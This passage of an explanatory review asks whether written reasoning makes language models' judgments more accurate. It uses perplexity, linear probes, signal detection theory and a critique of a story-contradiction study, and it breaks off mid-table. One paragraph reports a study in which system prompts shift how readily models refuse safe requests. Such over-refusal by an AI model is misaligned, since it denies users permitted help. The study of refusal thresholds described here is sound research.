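# Does written reasoning make language models' explicit judgments more accurate?

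## Internal signals, explicit judgments and how both are scored

Large language models are computer programs that predict text, and people now also use them to judge text, for example to grade an essay, find conflicting clauses in a contract, or locate the faulty step in a proof. Many current models write out reasoning before they give a verdict. Experiments that test whether this reasoning makes the verdict more accurate borrow heavily from psychology, which has studied the accuracy of human judges for much longer.

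Suppose a story establishes that Mary has been a strict vegetarian for years, and she later orders a cheeseburger. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of stories, one with a contradiction like this and one in which the same event fits. Internally, the models assigned the event a lower probability when it was contradictory, but most models' explicit ratings of the two versions differed by less than one point on a seven-point coherence scale. Would those ratings improve if the models first wrote out their reasoning?

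### Token probabilities and perplexity

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, illustrate this with a sentence that breaks off after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully": blue, green and clear are likely continuations, and refrigerator is not. The model first computes a raw score s for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

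p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, and raising it flattens the distribution. To generate text, the program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

The same probabilities can score text that somebody else wrote. Perplexity measures how unlikely the model finds a stretch of N tokens, given everything before it:

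perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding text))

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four words "Mary ordered a cheeseburger" have probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4 in a story where Mary eats anything. The perplexity is 4. If Mary is a vegetarian in another version of the story, and this lowers the probability of "cheeseburger" to 1/64 without changing the others, the perplexity doubles to 8. A higher perplexity shows that the sentence is less expected in that context, but it doesn't show that the model has registered a contradiction, because a good plot twist also raises perplexity.

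### Activations and linear probes

Activations are the numbers that the network computes between the input and the probabilities. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains them for readers from psychology. The network has several dozen layers, and each layer computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every position in the text. A mechanism called attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at earlier positions, but never on later ones. The answer comes from the final layer's state at the last position. Whatever the model has computed about Mary's diet can therefore affect the verdict only if it reaches that position, directly or through other positions.

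A linear probe tests what a model's activations contain. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the tool to study the role of individual layers. The researcher runs the model over many stories already labelled as flawed or sound and records the activations h at one position and one layer. Without changing the model, the researcher then trains a simple classifier, which learns weights w and a constant b so that the weighted sum w·h + b is high for flawed stories and low for sound ones. The probe's accuracy is measured on stories left out of training. Both versions of a story have to be in the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the probe could score better by recognising the topic.

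A probe's high accuracy can be misleading, because a flexible enough classifier may find some pattern for almost any labelling. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) therefore proposes training the same kind of probe on a control task with arbitrary labels, which it can solve only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of this literature, reports that linear probes tend to be highly selective and non-linear probes tend not to be, which is one reason to keep the classifier simple.

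Even when a probe is selective, it can be unclear where the information it detects comes from. Laubrock trained probes to separate human-written from AI-written German texts. They worked well and dropped to chance when the labels were shuffled, as they should. But a classifier that used only word frequencies, with no access to the model, did as well or better. The probes therefore showed that the distinction was available in the activations, but not that the model had worked out anything beyond the surface of the text. A probe alone also cannot establish that the model's answer uses the information.

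Internal sensitivity is a measurable difference in a model's probabilities or activations between two kinds of input, whether or not its answers differ. Perplexity and probes are two ways to detect it.

### Explicit judgments

An explicit judgment is the verdict or rating that the model states as its answer. Researchers mostly ask for it in three formats. On a rating scale, the model gives a story a number from 1 to 7. In a True/False question, it accepts or rejects a statement such as "the story is coherent". In a comparison, it receives two stories and names the flawed one. Because the model must choose one of the two, a general readiness to find fault cannot affect the result of a comparison. A tendency to choose whichever story comes first still can.

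A language model makes explicit judgments by predicting the next token. In an example from Stanford University lecture slides (2025), the prompt is an unfinished sentence about the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan", and the most probable next word is the classification. Researchers can therefore read a true-or-false judgment either by letting the model write "True" or "False" or by comparing the log probabilities of the two words. The comparison gives a graded score even if the written answer never changes.

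In Laubrock's authorship tests, models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions, so the written verdicts alone carried almost no information. The wording of the question can also affect the answer more than the text being judged does. The base version of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, labeled 89% of short chat messages AI-written with the answer options in one order and none of them with the options reversed. Careful studies average their results over different wordings and option orders.

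Internal measures also have the advantage that the experimenter knows which sentence contains the contradiction and measures there, often comparing the result with one from a matched story that has no contradiction. A model asked to rate a story isn't told which sentence to check. That difference alone makes some gap between probe results and the model's answers unsurprising.

### Written reasoning

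Written reasoning is the text that a model generates before its final answer. It is also called chain of thought, a reasoning trace or, in the study by de Langis and colleagues, "thought strings". The model predicts each token from the text before it, so its final verdict on Mary depends on both the story and what it has just written about the story. That reasoning can put a relevant fact, such as her vegetarianism, close to the answer, but it can also put a detail there that isn't in the story.

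There are two ways to get a model to reason in writing. The first is to prompt it, for example by asking it to think step by step, which works even on a model not trained specifically for extended reasoning. The second is to use a reasoning model, which is trained to do so by reinforcement learning or distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to rewarded answers more likely. In distillation, a model learns to imitate the reasoning traces of another reasoning model. One of the six models in the Mary study, a small Llama model from Meta, was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

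Comparing two separately trained models doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning. OLMo 3, for example, comes in a "Think" version for explicit reasoning and an "Instruct" version for conversation, both built from the same pretrained model. If "Think" judged stories better, the cause might be the text it writes before answering, or it might be the training, which changed the network in other ways too. Hybrid models allow a cleaner test because they can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. These two conditions are called reasoning on and reasoning off. With some reasoning models, researchers such as Laubrock insert an empty reasoning block into the prompt so that the next word has to be the answer. This also keeps the weights fixed, but a model that always reasoned in training may not be prepared to answer without reasoning.

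### Hits, false alarms and the decision threshold

Suppose a hybrid model judges 100 flawed and 100 sound stories, once with reasoning off and once with it on. All figures in this example are invented.

| Invented example | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed stories flagged, of 100 | 60 | 85 |
| Sound stories flagged, of 100 | 20 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity (d') | about 1.10 | about 1.16 |
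| Criterion (c) | about 0.29 | about −0.46 |
| Share of flags that are right if 5% of stories are flawed | about 14% | about 9% |

The hit rate (also called recall or true positive rate) is the share of flawed stories that the model flags. It rises from 60% to 85% with reasoning, so a test using only flawed stories would make reasoning look like a great success. But the false positive rate, or false alarm rate, which is the share of sound stories that the model flags, also rises, from 20% to 45%, while accuracy stays the same.

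Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers a way to read these numbers. It assumes that every story produces some amount of evidence for a flaw, that this evidence is higher on average for flawed stories, and that the judge flags a story once the evidence exceeds a decision threshold. Performance then has two components. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average evidence for flawed and for sound stories, in units of their spread. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. In the simplest version, both follow from the two rates:

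d' = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With reasoning off, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.20) is −0.842, which gives a d' of about 1.10 and a criterion of 0.29. A positive criterion means the judge is reluctant to flag stories. With reasoning on, d' is 1.16 and the criterion is −0.46, so the model is much more willing to flag stories but hardly better at telling flawed ones from sound ones. The 0.06 gain in d' is too small to mean much, because with 100 stories of each kind the standard error of each d' is about 0.2.

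A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the same result graphically. It plots the hit rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold at a fixed sensitivity. On the curve for the model with reasoning off, a threshold that flags 45% of the sound stories would catch about 83% of the flawed ones. With reasoning on, the model caught 85% at that false positive rate. The area under the curve (AUC or AUROC) is 0.5 for a judge at chance and 1 for a perfect one. It equals the accuracy an unbiased judge would reach when picking the flawed story from a pair with one flawed and one sound. Here it is 0.78 with reasoning off and 0.79 with reasoning on.

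Real models differ in this way too. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked at a benchmark that tests whether a model calls an external tool when it should. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it was needed, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, whether or not it was needed. Dong and colleagues also warn that a criterion estimated from yes/no labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples, so values from different benchmarks can't be compared. A fair comparison of a model with and without reasoning therefore has to use the same items.

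Changing the prompt is often enough to shift the threshold. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. All 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused more readily under prompts that put refusal first than under prompts that put answering first. Sensitivity changed less, and in no consistent direction. The three proprietary models were tested on only about 30 requests each. Refusing a request differs from judging a story, but an instruction to reason about possible contradictions also changes the prompt, so a shift in threshold is the first explanation to rule out when the hit rate rises.

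The simple formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for flawed and sound items, which may well be false. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions and took the log probability of each answer as the evidence for its correctness. If the variances are equal, the ROC curve plotted in z units should have a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions and close to 0.5 in some. If the curve in the invented example had a slope of 0.6, lowering the threshold until 45% of sound stories were flagged would yield only about 75 hits, and the 85 hits with reasoning on would count as a real improvement. It is unknown whether evidence about flawed stories behaves like Cacioli's evidence about correct answers. A study can check by collecting graded ratings and tracing the whole curve, but one that reports a single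 hit rate and false positive rate has to make an assumption about the variances.

### Base rates

The base rate, the share of items that are flawed, is often half in test sets but lower in ordinary writing. If it is 5%, 100 of every 2,000 stories contain a flaw. With reasoning off, the model in the example flags 60 of these and 380 sound stories, so about 14% of its flags are right. With reasoning on, it flags 85 flawed stories and 855 sound ones, so about 9% are right. An editor who wants to catch every plot hole may still prefer reasoning on, but anyone who wants to act on a flag without rereading the story will prefer it off.

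Telling a model the base rate does not ensure that it adjusts its answers by the right amount. Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. An ideal observer's log-odds for the answer "AI" would differ by ln 16, or 2.77, between the two cases. Base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, five of six models overshot, with shifts between 3.67 and 10.93. These models all answered without written reasoning, so this comparison does not test whether reasoning would bring them closer to the ideal value.

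### Three questions for the evidence

The claim that reasoning improves judgment raises three questions that need different measurements. The first is whether the model has an internal signal at all. Perplexity and probes address this, with controls for surface cues and for events that are merely unexpected. The second is whether reasoning carries that signal into the answer. To show this, sensitivity has to rise when the same model judges the same items with reasoning on; a higher hit rate is not enough. The third is whether reasoning adds errors of its own. A rise in false alarms might come from a lower threshold alone, so somebody has to read the traces and look for invented contradictions, which are false positives in which the reasoning names an inconsistency that the text does not contain.

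The second question concerns metacognition, which means monitoring one's own processing and using the results to control behaviour. A model that used its reasoning to detect an internal signal and correct its verdict accordingly would be doing something like this, at least functionally. But a better verdict is weak evidence of metacognition, because the model might have reread the story and noticed the vegetarianism the second time, without any access to its own earlier states. Confidence studies examine metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a model's stated confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Measures of this include meta-d'.

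## Story pairs with and without a contradiction

Albrecht and O'Brien wrote the story of Mary and the cheeseburger for a 1993 experiment on how people read. De Langis and colleagues reused it and other stories of the same design because psychologists had already tested them on human readers and published the data.

### The contradiction paradigm

The human experiment uses a method psychologists call the contradiction paradigm. An early passage describes Mary either as a strict vegetarian or as someone who lives on junk food. After some neutral text in which her friend Joan arrives and they chat, people read the target sentence, "Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries." This sentence follows naturally from the ones just before it in both versions, so a reader who only connected neighbouring sentences would not notice the contradiction in the vegetarian version. But people take longer to read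 the sentence in that version.

Richter and Singer's (2017) review of this research, *Discourse updating*, reports the same slowdown for other kinds of information. Readers take longer to read "The instructor came in" if the main character was waiting outside her health club than if she was already inside. They also take longer to read that Claudia was waiting for Markus on a railway platform if her train was due after his. One explanation is that every new sentence automatically reactivates related material in memory, so "cheeseburger" reminds readers of Mary's diet even several sentences later.

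De Langis and colleagues took their stories from a more recent experiment, Rizzella and O'Brien's *When Prospective Information Conflicts with Current Information* (2024). Its target sentences fit a character's present but conflict with the character's future. Readers slowed down on the target sentence when the text had made the future event prominent. Otherwise they slowed down only on the sentence after it.

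A slower reading time shows that the conflict affected the reader, but it is not an explicit judgment of the story. The closest measure for language models is perplexity, which de Langis and colleagues note is known to be related to reading time. A model's explicit judgment is more like the task in *Validation of illustrated texts*, where people pressed one key if a sentence was consistent with the text so far and another if it was not. Reading times can't replace such judgments, because people sometimes notice an inconsistency and fail to report it. De Langis and colleagues compare their models only with human reading times and give no human coherence ratings for the stories, so it is unclear how low a careful person would rate the one about vegetarian Mary.

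### Stories, models and prompts

The dataset contains 50 stories in 25 pairs. Eighteen pairs come from Rizzella and O'Brien. The researchers wrote the other seven with the help of Anthropic's model Claude and revised them after feedback from psychologists. The two versions of a story differ only in a passage in the middle. They share the same introduction, target sentence and conclusion, so any difference in the target sentence's perplexity must come from the context.

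In 15 pairs, a character's behaviour conflicts with a trait, as with Mary, or with Kim, who pets every dog she sees and then hides from one. In the other ten, an event conflicts with its setting, as when the Smiths get caught in a rainstorm on holiday in the desert, or Tim puts on old jeans for a formal restaurant. Three people independently sorted the stories into these two types and mostly agreed (Krippendorff's α was 0.835, where 1 is perfect agreement). De Langis and colleagues expected language models to handle the two types differently, because a model can learn in training that deserts are dry but can learn only from the story that Kim loves dogs.

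The paper defines a text as incoherent if no single consistent interpretation of it is possible. Several of the stories don't meet this definition, since it can rain in deserts, some people wear jeans to formal restaurants, and even a strict vegetarian can give up the diet after ten years. A judge who notices the oddity and still rates the story six out of seven has not clearly made a mistake, so the difference between the two versions' ratings is more informative than either rating alone.

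All six models have openly available weights, because the researchers needed access to the models' activations. Four are ordinary instruction-tuned models. They are Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. The other two write out their reasoning before answering. One is the 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the other is Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. The researchers rounded the weights of the two largest models to four bits to fit them on a single graphics card.

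Each story appeared in 30 prompts, which combined three wordings of the instruction with ten layouts that varied in punctuation and spacing. The prompts include a notice that a question about the story will follow, but the question itself comes after the story. The model can attend only to earlier text, so its activations at the word "cheeseburger" cannot depend on the question being about coherence. With written reasoning, the model can go through the story again after reading the question.

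One of the three wordings asks the model to "rate the quality of the story" on a scale from poor to high coherence, so a third of the coherence ratings may partly be ratings of the story's quality.

### Perplexity and probes

The table shows how accurately each measure separates coherent from incoherent stories, where 0.5 is chance. The last two columns give the difference between the two versions' mean coherence ratings, first as recomputed from the means in the paper and then as the paper reports it.

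| Model | Perplexity of target | Probe at target | Probe at story's end | Coherence response | Rating gap, recomputed | Rating gap, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.880 | 0.850 | 0.667 | 0.594 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.880 | 0.942 | 0.817 | 0.765 | 1.86 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.689 | 0.800 | 0.683 | 0.720 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.830 | 0.958 | 0.817 | 0.707 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
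| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 0.845 | 0.850 | 0.600 | 0.517 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 0.772 | 0.842 | 0.625 | 0.737 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

In every model, the target sentence has a much higher average perplexity in the incoherent version. For the trait stories among the original 18 pairs, the average rises from 6.3 to 11.7 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 9.7 to 16.8 in Qwen3-8B.

De Langis and colleagues report that perplexity rises more when an event violates its setting than when a character violates a trait, and they take this as a sign that the models rely more on world knowledge than on the story. The absolute rise is larger for the setting stories (from 16.0 to 31.3 in Llama 3.1 70B), but even in the coherent versions, their target sentences had perplexities 2.4 to 3.4 times as high as those in the trait stories. Because perplexity is an exponential measure, the ratio between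 the contradictory and coherent versions is a better guide to the contradiction's effect, and by that measure most of the asymmetry disappears. In Llama 3.1 70B, mean perplexity rises by a factor of 1.96 for setting stories and 1.86 for trait stories. The factor is larger for setting stories in four models and for trait stories in the other two. Probes also did better on the setting stories, which supports the researchers' interpretation, but there were only ten pairs of one type and 15 of the other.

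The comparison with people is weaker still. De Langis and colleagues conclude that human readers show no such asymmetry, because they spent about as long on the target sentences of the setting stories (1,968 milliseconds on average) as on those of the trait stories (1,914). The comparison depends on whether a contradiction slowed readers down more in one type of story than in the other, which these averages don't show. De Langis and colleagues didn't test that because the human data were too sparse.

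The researchers trained one probe per layer at the last token of the target sentence. They divided the story pairs into ten groups and tested each probe on each group after training it on the other nine. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.96 at the target and fell to between 0.60 and 0.82 at the last token of the story.

De Langis and colleagues mention two possible explanations for this drop. The distinction may fade as the model processes the rest of the story, or it may stay stored at the target sentence without being copied forward to the end, so that later positions can still retrieve it through attention. In favour of the first, they point out that Llama 3.1 70B has both the best probe result at the story's end and the best ratings. But Qwen2.5 72B does equally well on that probe, and its rating gap is less than half of Llama's.

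Much of the gap between internal and explicit accuracy, such as 0.85 against 0.59 in the smaller Llama, may come from the unequal conditions of the test rather than from the model failing to report what it has registered. Only the probe was given labelled examples and the location of the contradiction. In their December 2025 preprint, de Langis and colleagues acknowledged that this could make the internal results more vulnerable to confounding than the behavioural ones. The published version replaces that passage with a new experiment and keeps only a short remark that the internal measures depend on knowing where the contradiction is.

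The probe at the story's end is a fairer comparison with the responses than perplexity at the target, because neither the probe nor the responses are given the location of the contradiction. The gap between probe and responses is much smaller, and in two models the responses are more accurate. Qwen2.5 7B scores 0.720 in its responses and 0.683 on the probe, and Qwen3-8B scores 0.737 and 0.625. Qwen2.5 7B's responses are also slightly more accurate than perplexity at the target. The large gaps between perplexity and responses are mostly in the two small Llama models.

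De Langis and colleagues also probed only at the target sentence and at the end. As a control, they could easily have probed just before the target sentence, when nothing contradictory has happened yet. The target sentence is the same in both versions, so a probe can only succeed by using information from the middle passage, but that information need not concern the conflict. For example, the passages that set up a contradiction may share strict or emphatic wording ("refused", "strict vegetarian for ten years") that those in the coherent versions lack. If a probe already did well before the target sentence, its success at the target would be little evidence that it detects incoherence.

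The choice of layer inflates the accuracies somewhat. For the new experiment in the published version, the researchers tested every layer and reported the one with the highest test accuracy. They don't say how they chose the layer for the earlier results, but they give one figure per model, which suggests they used the same procedure. With 50 stories, accuracy at chance has a standard error of about 0.07, and the best of several dozen layers can easily reach 0.6 by luck. The results of 0.600 and 0.625 at the story's end may therefore be no better than chance. The results at the target are too high to be explained by luck.

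### Unexpected and incoherent events

A cheeseburger is also an unexpected order for a vegetarian. Perplexity measures how unexpected an event is given what came before, but not whether it is incoherent, meaning that it can't be reconciled with what came before.

In the preprint, de Langis and colleagues raised this problem but wrote that they could not investigate it with their dataset. For the published version, they investigated it using a third kind of story, borrowed from a 1998 study by O'Brien and others. A qualified story includes the material that seems to conflict with the target sentence but adds an explanation that removes the conflict. In Mary's case, Joan overheard people at a party talking about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed that they meant Mary. The story still contains the words "vegetarian", "health nut" and "cauliflower", but nothing in it prevents Mary from eating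 a cheeseburger.

Human readers can only partly take such explanations into account. Richter and Singer report that people regularly read the target sentence faster in qualified stories than in contradictory ones, but in most experiments they still read it more slowly than in stories where the issue never arose. This happened even when the text said that Mary's vegetarianism was a joke or a lie. In *Revising what readers know*, Rapp and Kendeou class this as a failure of revision. The finding is disputed. A 2004 study by Zwaan and Madden favoured the view that readers update completely, and O'Brien and colleagues responded in 2010 with new materials that again produced a slowdown. The slowdown disappeared when the text gave a cause for the change, such as Mary giving up vegetarianism on her doctor's advice.

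De Langis and colleagues trained probes to separate qualified from incoherent stories. Accuracy was between 0.41 and 0.64, compared with 0.80 to 0.92 for separating coherent from incoherent stories in the same experiment. Only the two largest models, at 0.64 and 0.62, were clearly above chance, and even those scores come from the best layer. They conclude that the models may have no robust representation of coherence and that the earlier probes may have detected something associated with it, such as unexpectedness.

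A third comparison in the results, which the paper doesn't discuss, makes it less clear which explanation is right. The table compares all three results with each explanation's predictions, assuming the cheeseburger is still unexpected in the qualified story.

| Stories compared | If the probe detects incoherence | If the probe detects unexpectedness | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
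| Incoherent and coherent | high | high | 0.80–0.92 |
| Incoherent and qualified | high | about 0.5 | 0.41–0.64 |
| Coherent and qualified | about 0.5 | high | 0.43–0.54 |

Neither explanation fits. If the probes respond to unexpectedness, they should separate the qualified story, where the order is surprising, from the one where Mary loves junk food, but they don't. Assuming that the qualified stories lie halfway between the other two doesn't explain the results either. Llama 3.1 8B separates coherent from incoherent stories with an accuracy of 0.84, so a halfway position would give about 0.69 for each of the other comparisons, assuming equal variances. The actual accuracies are 0.58 and 0.48.

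The probes for qualified stories were most likely too weak to detect whatever difference there was. The added explanations vary in content from story to story, and the paper doesn't state how many of the 25 stories have a qualified version. The distilled Llama's value of 0.41 is also strange, because it comes from the best layer, which should score above 0.5 even if the probes found nothing.

The experiment weakens the claim that the models register incoherence as such, because the only evidence for it was a probe result that unexpectedness, or some shared feature of the middle passages, could also produce. It doesn't establish that unexpectedness is the right explanation. Measuring the perplexity of the target sentence in the qualified version would show directly whether the order is still unexpected there. A second test would apply the probe trained on coherent and incoherent stories to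 the qualified ones, without retraining it. If the probe classified them as incoherent, it would be responding to the mention of vegetarianism or to surprise. If it classified them as coherent, the case for a representation of coherence would be stronger than it is from the published results.

### Ratings and True/False answers

All six models rated the coherent stories highly, with means between 6.17 and 6.63 on the seven-point scale. They differed in how much lower they rated the incoherent versions. Llama 3.1 70B gave these 4.61 on average and Qwen3-8B gave them 5.00, while Qwen2.5 7B gave them 6.61, almost the same as its average for the coherent versions.

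None of the six printed differences in coherence ratings exactly equals the difference between the printed means. Most of the discrepancies are small, but for Llama 3.1 8B, de Langis and colleagues list means of 6.26 and 6.03 and a difference of 0.00 instead of 0.23. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference should be 1.86, but both the table and the text give 1.66. The preprint contains the same figures. Separate results for the original 18 pairs support the recomputed values, with differences of 0.23 and 1.75 for these two models. The printed differences may come from a subset of the answers, for instance those where the model gave a valid rating for both versions, but the paper mentions no such selection. The discrepancies don't change the broad result that four of the six models rate the two versions less than one point apart on average.

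Quality ratings hardly differ between the two versions. The largest gap is 0.39, again in Llama 3.1 70B, and the printed differences for quality are correct. This isn't obviously a failure, since whether a contradiction makes a short story worse depends on what else the judge values. The models' quality and coherence ratings were only weakly to moderately correlated (r = 0.33).

The researchers also asked for a True or False answer to the statement that the story seems coherent and consistent, and report that this format did not improve performance. They instructed the models to answer only with True or False, so the ordinary models could not reason in writing. They plot accuracy separately for coherent and incoherent stories, as a signal detection analysis requires, but don't calculate sensitivity or a criterion.

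It is unclear how accuracy was calculated for the coherence responses, where it ranges from 0.52 to 0.77. It may be the share of correct True/False answers, or how often the coherent version received the higher rating. The table's caption describes coherence ratings as above chance only for large models, but the table lists 0.720 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.737 for Qwen3-8B, both small models. The 0.720 is also hard to reconcile with Qwen2.5 7B's ratings, which differ by only 0.02 on average between the two versions, unless the coherent version usually received the slightly higher rating.

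If the column does contain True/False accuracy, the choice of format matters more than the paper suggests. Qwen2.5 7B would be right 72% of the time when it has to accept or reject a story, even though its ratings of the two versions barely differ. The model would therefore have had the information for an explicit judgment, but its ratings would barely have reflected it.

Qwen3-8B's quality ratings have an accuracy of 0.414, below the chance level of 0.5, although it rated the coherent stories higher on average. This could happen if the researchers compared the ratings of the two versions of each story and counted ties as errors, but then 0.5 would be the wrong value for chance.

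### The two reasoning models

De Langis and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models' final ratings "do not substantially improve". They base this on comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5 7B, and the distilled Llama with Llama 3.1 8B.

The Qwen ratings contradict the claim. Qwen2.5 7B rates coherent stories only 0.02 points higher than incoherent ones. The gap is 1.17 points for Qwen3-8B, more than the 0.68 for Qwen2.5 72B, a model nine times its size. Harsher rating alone doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two small models, because Qwen3-8B rates coherent stories 0.46 points lower than Qwen2.5 7B does, but incoherent ones 1.61 points lower. However, ratings near the top of a scale are compressed, so a general shift could affect the two kinds of story unequally. Still, Qwen3-8B's explicit ratings clearly reflect the contradictions more than its predecessor's do.

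That doesn't show that the written reasoning is responsible, because Qwen3 is a later generation than Qwen2.5 and was trained differently. Qwen3-8B can run with reasoning on or off, so the researchers could have tested it both ways on the same stories, but they report results only with reasoning on.

Recomputed from the means, the gap is 0.23 in the ordinary Llama model and 0.20 in the distilled one, so there is no gain from reasoning. The printed gaps are 0.00 and 0.28, which would be a slight gain. These two models are at least of the same size and family, but learning to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning may have weakened the distilled model's other abilities, so its low result can't be attributed to the reasoning text alone.

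Response accuracy points to smaller effects. It is 0.737 for Qwen3-8B and 0.720 for Qwen2.5 7B, a difference of 0.017. In the Llama pair it falls from 0.594 to 0.517. For an accuracy p measured on n stories, the standard error is roughly

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.73 and n = 50, the standard error of one value is about 0.06, and that of a difference between two such values is about 0.09. The Qwen result is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.16 to a gain of 0.19, and the Llama result with anything from a loss of 0.27 to a gain of 0.12. These ranges are rough because they treat the 50 stories and the two models' errors as independent. An analysis by pairs could be more precise. The 30 prompts reduce the noise in the answer to each story, but they don't add stories, and the 50 stories have only 25 different plots. Benchmarks with planted plot holes have more and longer stories, but without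 such closely matched pairs.

The data therefore cannot show that reasoning makes no difference. An improvement of ten percentage points in accuracy, which would matter to anyone who uses a model as an editor, could easily have gone undetected. Two small reasoning models still made many mistakes on short, simple stories. The newer one, Qwen3-8B, dates from 2025, and the study includes no large reasoning model.

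De Langis and colleagues also read some of the reasoning traces and found that they "sometimes" treat consistent details as contradictions or refer to events that did not happen. They print one example, from Qwen3-8B, about a man named Bill whose walks and workouts are compatible. In the part of the trace that checks for inconsistencies, the statement that Bill "does additional workouts before and after his walks" is followed by "That's a bit odd" and then by the suggestion that the walking may itself be part of his exercise.

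The example shows what an invented contradiction can look like, but the paper doesn't report how often such errors occur. It also doesn't report how many traces were read, how they were selected, which version of Bill's story this trace is about, or what rating followed. The model partly retracts its objection in the trace, so it may have given the story a seven, in which case the verdict would not be a false positive.

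Qwen3-8B probably did not often invent contradictions and mark coherent stories down for them, since its mean rating for those stories would then be low. The mean is 6.17, identical to the distilled Llama's and close to the 6.26 of the ordinary Llama of the same size. It could still include a few badly misjudged stories. Measuring how often the model invented contradictions would require reading the traces for all 25 coherent stories under all 30 prompts (750 per model for the coherence rating alone), or at least a random sample of them.

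In the paper's other trace, which concerns quality, Qwen3-8B writes that a good story usually has coherence, character development and a plot. In the preprint, de Langis and colleagues claimed in the heading above the traces that reasoning models "reveal partial metacognitive awareness". The published heading mentions metacognitive awareness without attributing it to the models. This change is justified because it is general knowledge that good stories are coherent, and no measurement in the experiment connects the reasoning to the model's own earlier response to the contradictory sentence.

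## Measurements inside the model before and during reasoning

The story pairs show a gap that earlier studies measured with grammar and facts. Those studies used far more test items, but none compared the same model with and without reasoning. Two studies from 2026 address the question more directly because they read a model's activations while it writes its reasoning, which shows roughly when the answer settles.

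### Grammar and facts

A researcher can test whether a model has learned that "Every child has studied" is correct English and "Every child have studied" is not by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences, or by asking it whether each one is good English. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, used both methods on six models, from a Flan-T5 with 80 million parameters to OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They also tested how well the models predicted the last word of a sentence and whether the models preferred a plausible ending ("The archer released the arrow") to an implausible one ("The archer released the interview").

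Direct probabilities gave the best results in nearly every comparison. Answers correlated more weakly with the direct probabilities as the questions became less like plain next-word prediction. Even asking a model which word was most likely to come next produced different probabilities from letting it continue the sentence. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

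Part of the gap in the grammar task comes from the decision threshold. The direct method compares the two sentences of a pair, but the yes/no question presents one at a time, so a model that says "yes" to both gets one wrong even if it is more confident about the grammatical one. When Hu and Levy showed both sentences together and asked which was better, accuracy rose in every model that performed above chance. Direct probabilities still did better in most cases, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole gap. The models answered with a single word or number, without written reasoning. Hu and Levy say a reasoning trace may correct a model's errors, but they didn't test whether it would narrow this gap.

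In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets in their own words. They then trained linear probes to predict from the models' activations whether each answer was right. The probes' performance depended heavily on which token's activations they used. In a response such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", they worked best at "Hartford". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, the probe's AUC was 0.85 at the answer itself and 0.71 at the last token of the response.

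A probe at the last token of the question reached 0.76 before the model had written anything. There was no answer yet to contain a mistake, so the probe must have picked up something about the question, probably how likely the model was to get it right. This may also be much of what the other probes detect.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one. All 30 answer the same question, so knowing that the question is hard doesn't help to choose between them. The table compares the accuracy of the probe's choice with that of the most frequent answer and of the greedy answer, which the model produces by always taking the most probable token.

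| Model | Questions | Greedy answer | Most frequent of 30 | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Trivia | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Pronouns (WinoBias) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Trivia | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
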